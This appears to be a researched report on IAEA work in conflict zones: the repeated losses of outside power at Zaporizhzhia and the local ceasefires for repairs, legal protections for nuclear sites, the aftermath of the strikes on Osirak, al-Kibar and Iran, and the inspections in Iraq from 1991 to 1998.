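Before the full-scale invasion, ten outside power lines supplied the plant, according to The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet. Only two were still in use at the start of 2026, the 750-kilovolt Dniprovska line and the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1 line. The plant lost Dniprovska on 24 March, and some of the damage was to cables above the Dnipro river. Since then, any failure of Ferosplavna-1 has cut the plant off from the grid.

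Ferosplavna-1 failed at 05:28 on 25 November, "reportedly" because of military activity, according to the IAEA. Energoatom put the failure at 04:28, which is probably the same moment, since the occupied plant appears to keep Moscow time and Energoatom uses Kyiv time.

Four emergency diesel generators started automatically. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the IAEA puts the plant's total at 19, while The Insider cites a count of 20 from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. One generator may have been out of service. Until September 2026, every available generator started when outside power failed. Since 25 September, only four have started automatically, and staff have to start the others. This saves fuel but makes the plant depend more on four generators and on staff who can react quickly if one fails.

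Staff soon shut down two of the four diesel generators. They also turned off the heating, although the temperature had dropped to freezing, and stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. Only the pumps for the spent fuel pools at Units 1 and 6 kept running. The coolant began to warm but stayed within normal limits, and operators planned to restart the reactor pumps from time to time. On 26 November the IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel to run two generators for more than ten days.

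The reserve was low because the plant had burned diesel for 18 days in August and September, and the IAEA had not heard of any new delivery since March. The agency was negotiating with both sides over fresh supplies. Yevgenia Yashina, spokeswoman for the plant's Russian management, said Ukrainian attacks on the access roads made deliveries unsafe, according to Vesti.ru (2026).

On 30 November Likhachev said that a ceasefire for repairs would presumably start on 5 December. Rosatom's press office said that Ukraine had not yet replied, according to *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026). On 4 December, Yashina still had no word of a ceasefire or repairs starting, the Russian news agency Prime (2026) reported. By then the plant had run on diesel for nine days. The IAEA had estimated that the diesel would last "more than ten days", so it could run out as early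 as around 6 December, although it may last much longer.

This was the 28th complete loss of outside power since the invasion and the 17th of 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). The ninth was on 4 July 2025, so the plant had nine losses in more than three years and then 19 in less than 17 months. The count includes losses of very different lengths. The one on 26 April 2026 lasted about an hour, and the one that began on 20 August lasted 18 days.

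### How a local ceasefire works

On 20 August, fighting north of the Dnipro cut the Ferosplavna-1 power line. The IAEA needed both armies to hold their fire around the damaged section. It usually seeks such a pause by proposing a time window to each side. The ceasefire began on 5 September. After crews cleared mines, Ukrainian technicians repaired the line over three days while the IAEA monitored the work. Power returned on 7 September.

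Both sides had to cooperate because the line carries electricity from the Ukrainian grid to a plant that Russia holds. As the work began, The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine's occupied nuclear plant* (2026) reported that disputes between the Russian and Ukrainian authorities could still prevent reconnection even if the line was repaired.

Both sides benefit from agreeing because it reduces the risk of an accident, which could harm the many Russian personnel at the plant and contaminate Ukrainian land. It also keeps the plant connected to the Ukrainian grid, which fits Ukraine's claim to own the plant. Neither side gives up territory or has to admit that it broke the power line.

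The plant recovered from its first nine losses of outside power, up to July 2025, before the IAEA had arranged any ceasefires for repairs. Ceasefires became necessary when crews could no longer reach the damage safely. In the autumn of 2025 the plant ran on diesel generators for almost a month, and regained outside power only after the IAEA had agreed ceasefire zones with both sides, according to *Russia proposes local ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). By January 2026, four ceasefires had allowed crews to make five repairs.

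The repairs of 2026 have not held up well:

| Ceasefire | What technicians repaired | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, January | The 330-kilovolt backup line, back on 19 January | Lost again on 10 February, after 22 days |
| Sixth, June | The 750-kilovolt Dniprovska line | Still out of service in December |
| Seventh, September | Ferosplavna-1, back on 7 September | Total power losses on 8 and 25 November, if not earlier |
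| Eighth, October | Equipment connecting the plant to Ferosplavna-1 | Fighting destroyed it by 18 November |

The June repair took months of negotiation, but the plant could not use the line because a substation 100 km away was damaged, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026). The line later suffered more serious damage. In mid-November the IAEA was seeking a ninth ceasefire to repair both the line and the substation. Ferosplavna-1 failed a week later, which made reconnecting the line more urgent.

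A local ceasefire protects the crew repairing a power line, but not the line after the crew leaves. Grossi said in November that he was "disappointed" that fighting had destroyed equipment repaired under a truce, according to UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. For repairs to last, the two armies would have to agree to spare the lines and substations permanently, which the third of Grossi's five principles already implies.

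### What the team cannot see or say

The team cannot go everywhere it needs to. The nuclear plant's 330-kilovolt supply runs through the switchyard of a neighbouring thermal power station. When fighting near the switchyard cut the line in February 2026, the team asked to inspect the damage. The switchyard had been closed to the IAEA for several years on security grounds, according to the agency's *Update 341*. The team therefore had to ask the nuclear plant for details of the damage to the line, one of the plant's last two power connections. The IAEA acknowledges that such restrictions limit its ability to report impartially and to judge whether both sides are observing the five principles.

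The IAEA also does not say who carried out an attack. On 30 May 2026 a drone hit the turbine hall of Unit 6, the first direct hit on the site since April 2024. IAEA experts found a hole in the wall and damage to the cladding of an empty pipe a few metres away, but the agency did not name an attacker, according to Euromaidan Press' *IAEA documents military activity near all Ukraine’s nuclear sites* (2026).

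The IAEA has practical reasons for not assigning blame for attacks. Its team usually sees the damage but not the launch, and the team's job is to assess safety, not to investigate attacks. An accusation could also lead one side to stop cooperating, and the IAEA needs that cooperation for access and for the next ceasefire. But under this policy, whoever is responsible avoids an authoritative finding against them.

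Others can sometimes infer who was probably responsible from where the damage occurred. UNN's *IAEA is negotiating a ninth truce at the Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) reports that Energoatom blamed Russian shelling for the November loss and said the damage was on the right bank of the Dnipro, 13 km from the Ferosplavna substation. Ukraine holds the right bank there, so Russian fire is the more likely explanation. The same reasoning would suggest that Ukraine struck the turbine hall, which Russia controls, though a single drone strike would be fairly easy to stage. National regulators are freer to assign blame. In mid-November, regulators from 38 countries warned that Russian strikes on Ukraine's grid were raising the risk of a nuclear accident that winter.

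The mission cannot protect the people who run the plant either. In April 2026 the plant told the IAEA that a drone attack had killed one person at its transport workshop, a few kilometres from the reactors. Another drone killed a plant employee on 9 November, and an explosion killed a second employee the next day. Such attacks also make it harder to keep experienced staff and to meet the third pillar.

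### Whether the mission is worth having

The strongest case for the mission is its role in arranging repairs. In September 2026 the plant was running short of diesel and faced a possible blackout before the seventh ceasefire let crews restore its power. The IAEA arranged the truce, and Russia and Ukraine accepted it, though they could perhaps have found another intermediary or dealt with each other directly.

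The mission is useful as an independent witness, but its experts cannot always inspect damage themselves. They could examine the hole in the turbine hall, so nobody had to rely on Russian photographs. In February, when the damage was in the switchyard, they had to rely on what the plant told them. Their reports include facts unwelcome to Russia, such as the presence of Russian troops at the site and the limits on access.

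Critics are right that the mission does not deter attacks on the power lines, which have failed more often in 2026 than in any earlier year of the war. Its effect on attacks against the plant itself is less clear, and nobody can say how many there would have been without it. The plant took no direct hit from April 2024 to May 2026, which would fit the idea that both armies were wary of striking a site with IAEA staff inside. But both also had other reasons to avoid a nuclear accident, and heavy shelling hit the site in November 2022, when the team was already there.

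Some critics also fear that the IAEA makes the occupation look normal, a concern Energoatom had before the first visit. Their suspicion grew in November 2026, when Grossi chose Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as one of his deputies. Ukraine has had sanctions on Ferapontov since 2023 for issuing licences to operate the occupied plant, according to UNN's *The head of the IAEA appointed a Russian as his deputy* (2026). Greenpeace told the Board that Russia might have leverage over Grossi, who needs Russia's support to become UN Secretary-General. Grossi called Ferapontov's appointment a "normal staffing issue" and said another Russian had previously held the post, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Normal staffing issue'*.

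Ferapontov's appointment raises a fair question about Grossi's independence, but it is weak evidence about the team at the plant, because Ferapontov is due to run the department that promotes nuclear energy and the IAEA has a separate one for safety. Whether the mission helps Russia depends partly on appearances, so counting outages or repairs cannot settle it. The IAEA's formal position is easier to check, and in its April 2026 update, after more than three years of dealing with Russian managers, it still called the site "Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya Nuclear Power Plant".

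## Military attacks on nuclear facilities and what the IAEA could do afterwards

International law gives nuclear power stations special protection in war, but much less to research reactors and enrichment plants, the sites that states have bombed to stop suspected weapons programmes. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Inspectors accounted for the nuclear fuel in Iraq. In Syria they first saw the reactor's fuel almost 19 years after the strike, and in Iran they have not yet entered any of the bombed plants.

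### The protection of power stations

Article 56 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations" if an attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe civilian losses. The ban holds even if the station is a legitimate military target. It also covers other military targets at or near the station if attacking them carries the same risk.

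A power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Even then, the attacker must take all practical precautions to avoid a release of radioactive material.

Article 56 binds only the states that joined the protocol. Russia and Ukraine both joined, so it applies at Zaporizhzhia, and its exception for electricity can't apply there because the reactors have generated none since 2022. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so the article does not bind any of the three as a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in 2005 that customary law, which binds every state, requires "particular care" when attacking a nuclear power station, which is a weaker duty than a ban.

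The article also does not cover research reactors, enrichment plants or stores of nuclear fuel. Of the Iranian sites attacked since 2025, only the Bushehr power plant is of a kind it protects. The ordinary rules of war apply to the others. An attacker may aim only at military objectives, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain, and must take precautions. The two sides usually disagree about whether an enrichment plant under safeguards is a military objective.

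An attack that respects all these rules may still be illegal, because the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

### The resolutions of 1985 and 1990

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Grossi reminded the Board of two resolutions by the IAEA's General Conference. As the IAEA quotes them, they provide that an armed attack on or threat against nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA's Statute. This wording is much broader than Article 56 because it covers every kind of civilian nuclear facility and includes threats as well as attacks.

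However, the General Conference can only make recommendations on such matters, so the resolutions are not binding. The Statute has no clause on attacks, and the claim that an attack violates it is the members' interpretation. The phrase about peaceful purposes also leaves a gap, because a government that bombs a nuclear plant nearly always denies that the plant is peaceful.

The 1990 resolution added that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act immediately. About four months later, the US-led coalition bombed two safeguarded reactors at Tuwaitha in Iraq, and the Council took no action against the coalition. In September 2025 Iran proposed a new resolution against such attacks, but withdrew it before a vote after the United States lobbied heavily against it.

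Some governments have accepted a binding ban on attacking nuclear facilities. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including research reactors and enrichment plants, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. The treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone has a similar clause. Iran has no such treaty with the countries that bombed it.

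### Osirak

Osirak was a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, designed to produce 40 megawatts of heat. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had declared the reactor. Iranian aircraft attacked Tuwaitha on 30 September 1980, soon after the Iran–Iraq war began, and did little damage. In November Iraq told the IAEA that the war made inspections temporarily impossible. Inspectors returned in January 1981 and accounted for all the fuel.

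The fuel that France had delivered by then contained about 12 kg of HEU, less than half a significant quantity. This made the two-month gap in inspections less alarming, but Iraq had shown that it could suspend them when it chose.

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqis and a French engineer. The reactor had not yet started up, so the attack released no significant radiation. Israel said that it had acted in self-defence, and that it had to strike before the reactor started up because a later attack could have spread fallout over Baghdad.

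Israel's main technical fear was that Iraq would place natural uranium around the core, let neutrons turn some of it into plutonium, and remove it between inspections. Roger Richter, an American who had resigned as an IAEA inspector, told a US Senate committee that month that inspectors might well miss this. Sigvard Eklund, then Director General, replied that inspectors had found no breach of Iraq's agreement and that Israel had in effect attacked the safeguards system as well.

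Hans Gruemm, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that cameras and more frequent visits would have exposed a large diversion once the reactor was running. The amount of uranium Iraq would have needed supports his argument. Uranium irradiated for weapons plutonium contains at most about a gram of plutonium per kilogram, so one significant quantity (8 kg) would have required at least 8 tonnes of uranium. Iraq would have had to move all of it in and out of a reactor where French technicians worked.

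Inspectors could miss smaller amounts, however. In the 1980s they did not notice when Iraq secretly irradiated some uranium in a different safeguarded reactor at Tuwaitha and separated a few grams of plutonium.

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 487 on 19 June 1981. It strongly condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards regime. The Council also recognized that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel has never opened its Dimona reactor to the IAEA. In September 1981, the IAEA General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel.

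The attack did not end inspections in Iraq. The French fuel had survived, and inspectors continued to check it until late 1990.

### Whether the strike worked

People who think the strike made matters worse often cite the Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza, who said Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 people and $400 million before the strike to 7,000 people and $10 billion after it. Hamza is an unreliable source because several of his claims before the 2003 invasion of Iraq proved false.

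For her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists who had worked in the nuclear programme. She found that before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. After the attack, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret effort to enrich uranium. She concludes that the strike set off a covert programme, though it also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

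Saddam may have intended to build a bomb anyway. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to show that he had talked since the late 1970s about how nuclear weapons would help him fight Israel. If he did intend to build one, the attack changed the speed and method of his programme more than its aim.

Iraq had no bomb ten years later, as defenders of the strike also point out, but the strike was only part of the reason. Iraq's enrichment work was also inefficient, and the 1991 war stopped it.

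Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got with Osirak, but the strike's effect on safeguards is clearer. Outsiders had been worried about a reactor that inspectors could visit. After the strike, Iraq worked mainly on enrichment, which it did not declare. Inspectors went to Tuwaitha to count the fuel but did not discover the enrichment work until after the 1991 war.

### Al-Kibar

Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, on 6 September 2007. Syria had not declared the site, and the IAEA did not know about it. The United States did not give the agency its evidence that the building was a reactor until April 2008. By then, Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the spot. ElBaradei, the Director General at the time, criticised Israel for bombing the site before the agency could inspect it and the United States for waiting so long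 to share its evidence.

Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008. Inspectors collected samples that contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but munitions normally use depleted uranium, and the IAEA considered the explanation unlikely. Syria refused further visits to the site and kept inspectors away from three other locations the IAEA thought were connected to it.

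In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The Board then voted to find Syria in non-compliance for building the reactor without declaring it and for failing to provide design information (IAEA, 2024). It also reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The civil war, which began that year, would have made inspections difficult even if Syria had agreed to them.

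### Syria reopens its file

Progress began in 2024, when Syria, still under Bashar al-Assad, let inspectors take samples at the three related locations, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that one of the three had a significant number of natural uranium particles. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. His successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised Grossi unrestricted access in June 2025, and inspectors took more samples that month.

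On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about a site that the agency had never heard of. American officials reportedly thought the site held yellowcake, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). Inspectors instead found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). The metal was much more revealing than yellowcake, because metal rods can go straight into a North Korean-type reactor. The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria had roughly one full load of fuel.

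Syria also began digging up al-Kibar. When inspectors visited on 29 August, crews had uncovered a cooling system that the IAEA called consistent with a nuclear reactor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA also found that one of the three related locations was for converting uranium or making fuel. The other two stored construction material, and Syria had planned to reprocess fuel at one of them.

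Grossi said a reactor of this type could quickly produce material for nuclear weapons (Murphy, 2026). Analysts have estimated the reactor's thermal power at about 25 megawatts. By the rule of thumb for such reactors, 300 days of operation would have produced nearly 7 kg of plutonium, a little less than one significant quantity.

Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, disagrees about the reactor's purpose. He told AFP that there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). His theory is compatible with the IAEA's findings, which show that Syria was building a reactor suited to making plutonium and planned to extract the plutonium, but not who would have used it.

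On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the investigation and terminated its 2011 finding. It said Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). Syria remains bound by its safeguards agreement, and the resolution encourages it to keep digging at al-Kibar, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026) reports. The uranium will stay in Syria, where the IAEA now monitors it. Syria has said it is interested in civilian nuclear power.

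### Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the attacks lasted until 24 June. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA lists seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material before the attacks affected them:

| Site | Facility | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Fuel Enrichment Plant | Enriching uranium in large underground halls |
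| Natanz | Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant | Enriching uranium and testing new centrifuges |
| Fordow | Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant | Enriching uranium inside a mountain |
| Isfahan | Uranium Conversion Facility | Turning uranium concentrate into gas for enrichment and other forms |
| Isfahan | Fuel Manufacturing Plant | Making reactor fuel |
| Isfahan | Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant | Making fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor |
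| Isfahan | Enriched UO2 Powder Plant | Turning enriched uranium into oxide powder |

The attacks also hit the unfinished reactor at Khondab, which contained no nuclear material, and a neighbouring plant that made heavy water.

The amount of damage varied among the affected sites. In June 2025 the IAEA reported that Israel had destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz and the site's electricity supply. A sudden loss of power can wreck centrifuges, which spin at very high speed. The agency later saw signs that bombs had also struck the underground halls at Natanz directly. At Fordow, American bombs left craters above the plant, and Grossi expected very significant damage because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration. Both assessments of underground damage were inferences from outside the plants.

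The IAEA reported no rise in radiation outside the sites. An enrichment plant has no reactor core full of fission products, so the danger was mainly from toxic uranium compounds inside the buildings. But Grossi warned the Security Council that a direct hit on the operating reactor at Bushehr could release a large amount of radioactivity.

The bombing damaged Iran's nuclear plants more than its uranium. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, later wrote that it had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). But the Arms Control Association thought the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived.

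### The damage in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Grossi told the Board that the IAEA had no indication that nuclear facilities had been hit (IAEA, 2026). The agency's emergency centre was trying to reach Iran's nuclear regulator, which had not responded. Radiation in neighbouring countries was normal.

Grossi's statement was out of date within a day. By early June the IAEA had compiled this list:

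| Site | When Iran reported attacks | What the IAEA saw in satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 12 and 21 March | Damage to the entrance buildings of the Fuel Enrichment Plant, seen on 3 March, and later to buildings not related to nuclear work |
| Bushehr | 4, 17 and 24 March, and 27 April | A damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor |
| Khondab heavy water plant | Reported an attack on 27 March | Severe damage, seen on 29 March |

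Press accounts often describe this more broadly. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), for example, says nuclear facilities "have also been hit" in the new war. That is correct for Natanz, but it could easily make readers imagine a second campaign like the one in June 2025. The heavy water plant does not count as a nuclear facility under safeguards, and the IAEA did not report damage to the reactor at Bushehr. The only listed damage to a facility that had held nuclear material was at the entrance to a plant that the 2025 attacks had already hit. The list does not cover the American strikes that resumed in July.

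The war also reached a nuclear power plant outside Iran. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant needed its diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026). Such an attack can endanger a reactor even if it doesn't hit the reactor itself, as the repeated power losses at Zaporizhzhia have shown.

### After the bombs

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 | Iran, 2025 |
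|---|---|---|---|
| Had the state declared the site? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did inspectors return to it? | Yes, until late 1990 | Once, in June 2008, and again by August 2026 | Not by early December 2026 |
| What could they establish? | That the declared fuel was still there | Traces of uranium in 2008; the reactor and its fuel in 2026 | The visible damage, from satellite images |
| What did they miss or still not know? | Secret enrichment work in the 1980s | Who would have used the plutonium | Where the enriched uranium is, and how much is left |

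A site's declaration lists what should be there, but it is of little use if inspectors can't check it. Iran had the best-documented sites of the three. Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times. Syria had declared nothing at al-Kibar, yet the IAEA now knows more about the uranium for that reactor than about Iran's stockpile.

Iraq's fuel was also easier to verify. It consisted of a few solid, intact items, and Iraq had a reason to show them because a clean inspection record supported its case against Israel. Iran's material is mostly uranium hexafluoride in cylinders, some of which may have burst or been moved. Iraq admitted inspectors in the 1980s while it was at war with Iran, so war alone does not explain why Iran keeps inspectors out. However, Iraq did not face the prospect of repeated air raids on its nuclear sites by a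 much stronger enemy, as Iran does.

In a statement that Farrey delivered in September 2026, the Western powers told Iran that it could choose a different path, "as we have seen elsewhere in the Board this week". They evidently meant Syria, whose file the Board had closed the day before. The comparison is not very encouraging, because Assad's government did not admit to the reactor in the 13 years after the non-compliance finding and the report to the Security Council. The admission came from a new government, which had no reason to protect his secret.

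## Inspection imposed by a ceasefire: Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq wider powers than any state has accepted voluntarily. By 1998 they had uncovered and dismantled a nuclear weapons programme that ordinary safeguards had missed for a decade. They were then shut out of the country for almost four years, during which US intelligence agencies came to believe wrongly that Iraq had restarted the programme.

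### The fuel between two inspections

Before the war, the IAEA inspected the Tuwaitha nuclear centre twice a year. Two research reactors there used HEU fuel from France and the Soviet Union. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to turn this fuel into a bomb within six months. According to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, they planned to divert the fuel after the IAEA's routine inspection in November, so that inspectors would still find all of it in place.

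Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Iraq later declared 175 fuel elements at its reactors, containing 39.5 kg of HEU with an average enrichment of 84%. They held about 33 kg of U-235, or one and a third significant quantities. The 107 fresh and lightly irradiated elements accounted for about 22 kg of the U-235, just under the one significant quantity to which the IAEA's one-month detection goal applies.

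Engineers equipped shielded cells at Tuwaitha to dissolve one fuel element a day, starting with the least radioactive. By mid-January 1991 the equipment was ready, and workers had cut the ends off one element. Coalition aircraft began bombing on 17 January and destroyed the building.

Without the bombing, Iraq could have dissolved the 107 easier fuel elements by early May, about when the next routine inspection was due. Inspectors would probably have noticed that so much fuel was missing. Several inspectors later estimated that Iraq could have finished a bomb between the middle and the end of 1991, so they might have discovered the loss only weeks or months before then. Iraq could also have refused the inspection, as it did in 1980. The IAEA learned of the plan to use the fuel for a bomb only in August 1995.

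### What the ceasefire terms required

Security Council *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq accepted the resolution three days later, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes and made the IAEA responsible for the nuclear programme. The IAEA set up a separate Action Team for this work. UNSCOM assisted the IAEA and could name extra sites for it to inspect. Two more resolutions that year banned most nuclear activity in Iraq and approved plans for long-term monitoring.

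| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Iraq under the 1991 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine access | Agreed strategic points and records | Any site, person or document |
| Inspectors | The state may refuse them | Iraq had to accept them all |
| HEU and plutonium | The state may keep them under safeguards | The IAEA removed them |
| Nuclear work | Any peaceful activity | Only isotopes for medicine, farming and industry |
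| Pressure to comply | The Board can report the state to the Security Council | An oil embargo until Iraq complied, and the threat of air strikes |

The legal basis for the threat of air strikes was disputed. Resolution 687 did not expressly authorise anyone to bomb Iraq for obstructing inspectors. The United States and Britain argued that a serious breach of the ceasefire revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force, but other governments disagreed.

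Even with these powers, inspectors depended on Iraqis to open gates and answer questions. Iraq could refuse, but refusal now prolonged the embargo and risked an attack.

### The magnets and the documents

The first team arrived in May 1991 and found Tuwaitha in ruins. Iraqi staff readily showed them the irradiated HEU fuel, which they had buried in pits on farmland during the bombing. But *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that Iraqis had stripped other buildings of equipment and scattered debris to cover the traces. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the electricity supply was far larger than that work required.

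Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for electromagnetic separation, a method of enriching uranium. A magnetic field bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter U-235 ions bend slightly more than the U-238 ions, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned it as inefficient. Iraq chose it partly because published literature described it well and export controls did not cover most of the equipment.

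In late June a second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, but Iraq kept the team out for three days and moved the magnets. The inspectors then went to another camp without warning. Guards held them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with the equipment uncovered. Iraqis fired warning shots, according to PBS.

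On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium, but called the work peaceful. Its declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

In September, inspectors acting on foreign intelligence searched two buildings in central Baghdad and found evidence of a weapons programme. The first building held trunks of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them about six hours later, after removing some of those on weapon design. But several inspectors had hidden documents in their clothes. One of these documents was a progress report that identified Al Atheer, a supposed materials research centre, as a plant for developing and making nuclear weapons, according to Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*.

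The next day the team searched the programme's headquarters and refused to hand over the documents it found. Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in the car park from 24 to 28 September, while television broadcast the standoff around the world, then let them leave with the documents. In October Iraq admitted that it had studied weapon design and had built Al Atheer partly for that work.

The discoveries embarrassed the IAEA. Its inspectors had been visiting little more than a quarter of the Tuwaitha site, while Iraq did secret work in other buildings nearby. Dillon and Baute, successive leaders of the Action Team, blame the rules of the time more than the inspectors. The episode led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a state must describe every building on a nuclear site and give inspectors access.

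Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, argues that such powers would have prevented most of the hidden work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, but the protocol would have helped less at Tarmiya, where Iraq had declared no nuclear site. It is also much weaker than the 1991 resolutions, since it doesn't let inspectors go anywhere at any time.

### What inspectors removed and destroyed

Under the Council's timetable, the IAEA had 45 days to carry out its disposal plan once the Council had approved it, but the work took until February 1994. The IAEA flew out the fresh and lightly irradiated fuel in three shipments between November 1991 and June 1992. The highly irradiated fuel was harder to move, and some of it lay under the rubble of a bombed reactor. The last two shipments left on 4 December 1993 and 12 February 1994, according to the IAEA.

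Most of the other destruction was complete by November 1992. Inspectors had demolition crews blow up more than 50,000 square metres of buildings, including Al Atheer, and dispose of about 600 tonnes of special alloys. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports, counts more than 1,900 pieces of equipment destroyed or made unusable, while Dillon and Baute count more than 2,500.

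The team worked fast because it feared that inspections might soon end. Kelley (2023), who was one of its deputy leaders, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the team destroyed many items before examining them fully, including carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors that could have shown how Iraq's designs had developed. Kelley regards this as a serious mistake.

Iraq did even more damage to the evidence in the summer of 1991, when it secretly destroyed some of its own equipment and documents. Inspectors later had to dig in the desert to establish what had been there. Because no inspectors had witnessed the destruction, Iraq had trouble proving afterwards that it had kept no banned equipment.

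Wide powers also did not guarantee that inspectors would find everything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq expected him to disclose what he knew, so it admitted the 1990 diversion plan and revealed that it had run its centrifuge programme from Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad. Inspectors had visited Rashdiya in 1991 without recognising its importance. Iraq also handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents.

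By October 1997 the IAEA considered its understanding of Iraq's nuclear programme "technically coherent". It reported no sign that Iraq had made a nuclear weapon or could still produce a meaningful amount of weapon material. It also warned that inspectors searching a whole country could never rule out small hidden items.

### Monitoring until December 1998

From August 1994 the IAEA kept inspectors in Iraq almost continuously, to check that nobody was rebuilding the programme. They visited factories unannounced and interviewed scientists at work. They recorded the serial numbers of machine tools across the country and returned to see what each was being used to make. They tested rivers, air and vegetation for traces of nuclear activity. According to Kelley, they carried out about 1,500 visits and interviews in this period.

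The system was designed to detect the production of weapon material in time to stop it. It could miss theoretical work or a single test centrifuge, and it offered little protection if Iraq bought HEU abroad. Kelley reports that samples contaminated at the IAEA also led to mistaken accusations against Iraq, which prompted the agency to tighten its laboratory procedures.

By then most of the open disputes were between Iraq and UNSCOM. On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced a ban on American inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An Escalation of Tensions*. On 13 November it ordered them to leave, and UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, withdrew most of the other inspectors. The IAEA was absent for 23 days and needed more than 40 inspections in the two weeks after its return to restore the basis for its monitoring. The United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in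 Proscribed Activities* (1997) reports that the IAEA could then largely rule out banned activity during its absence.

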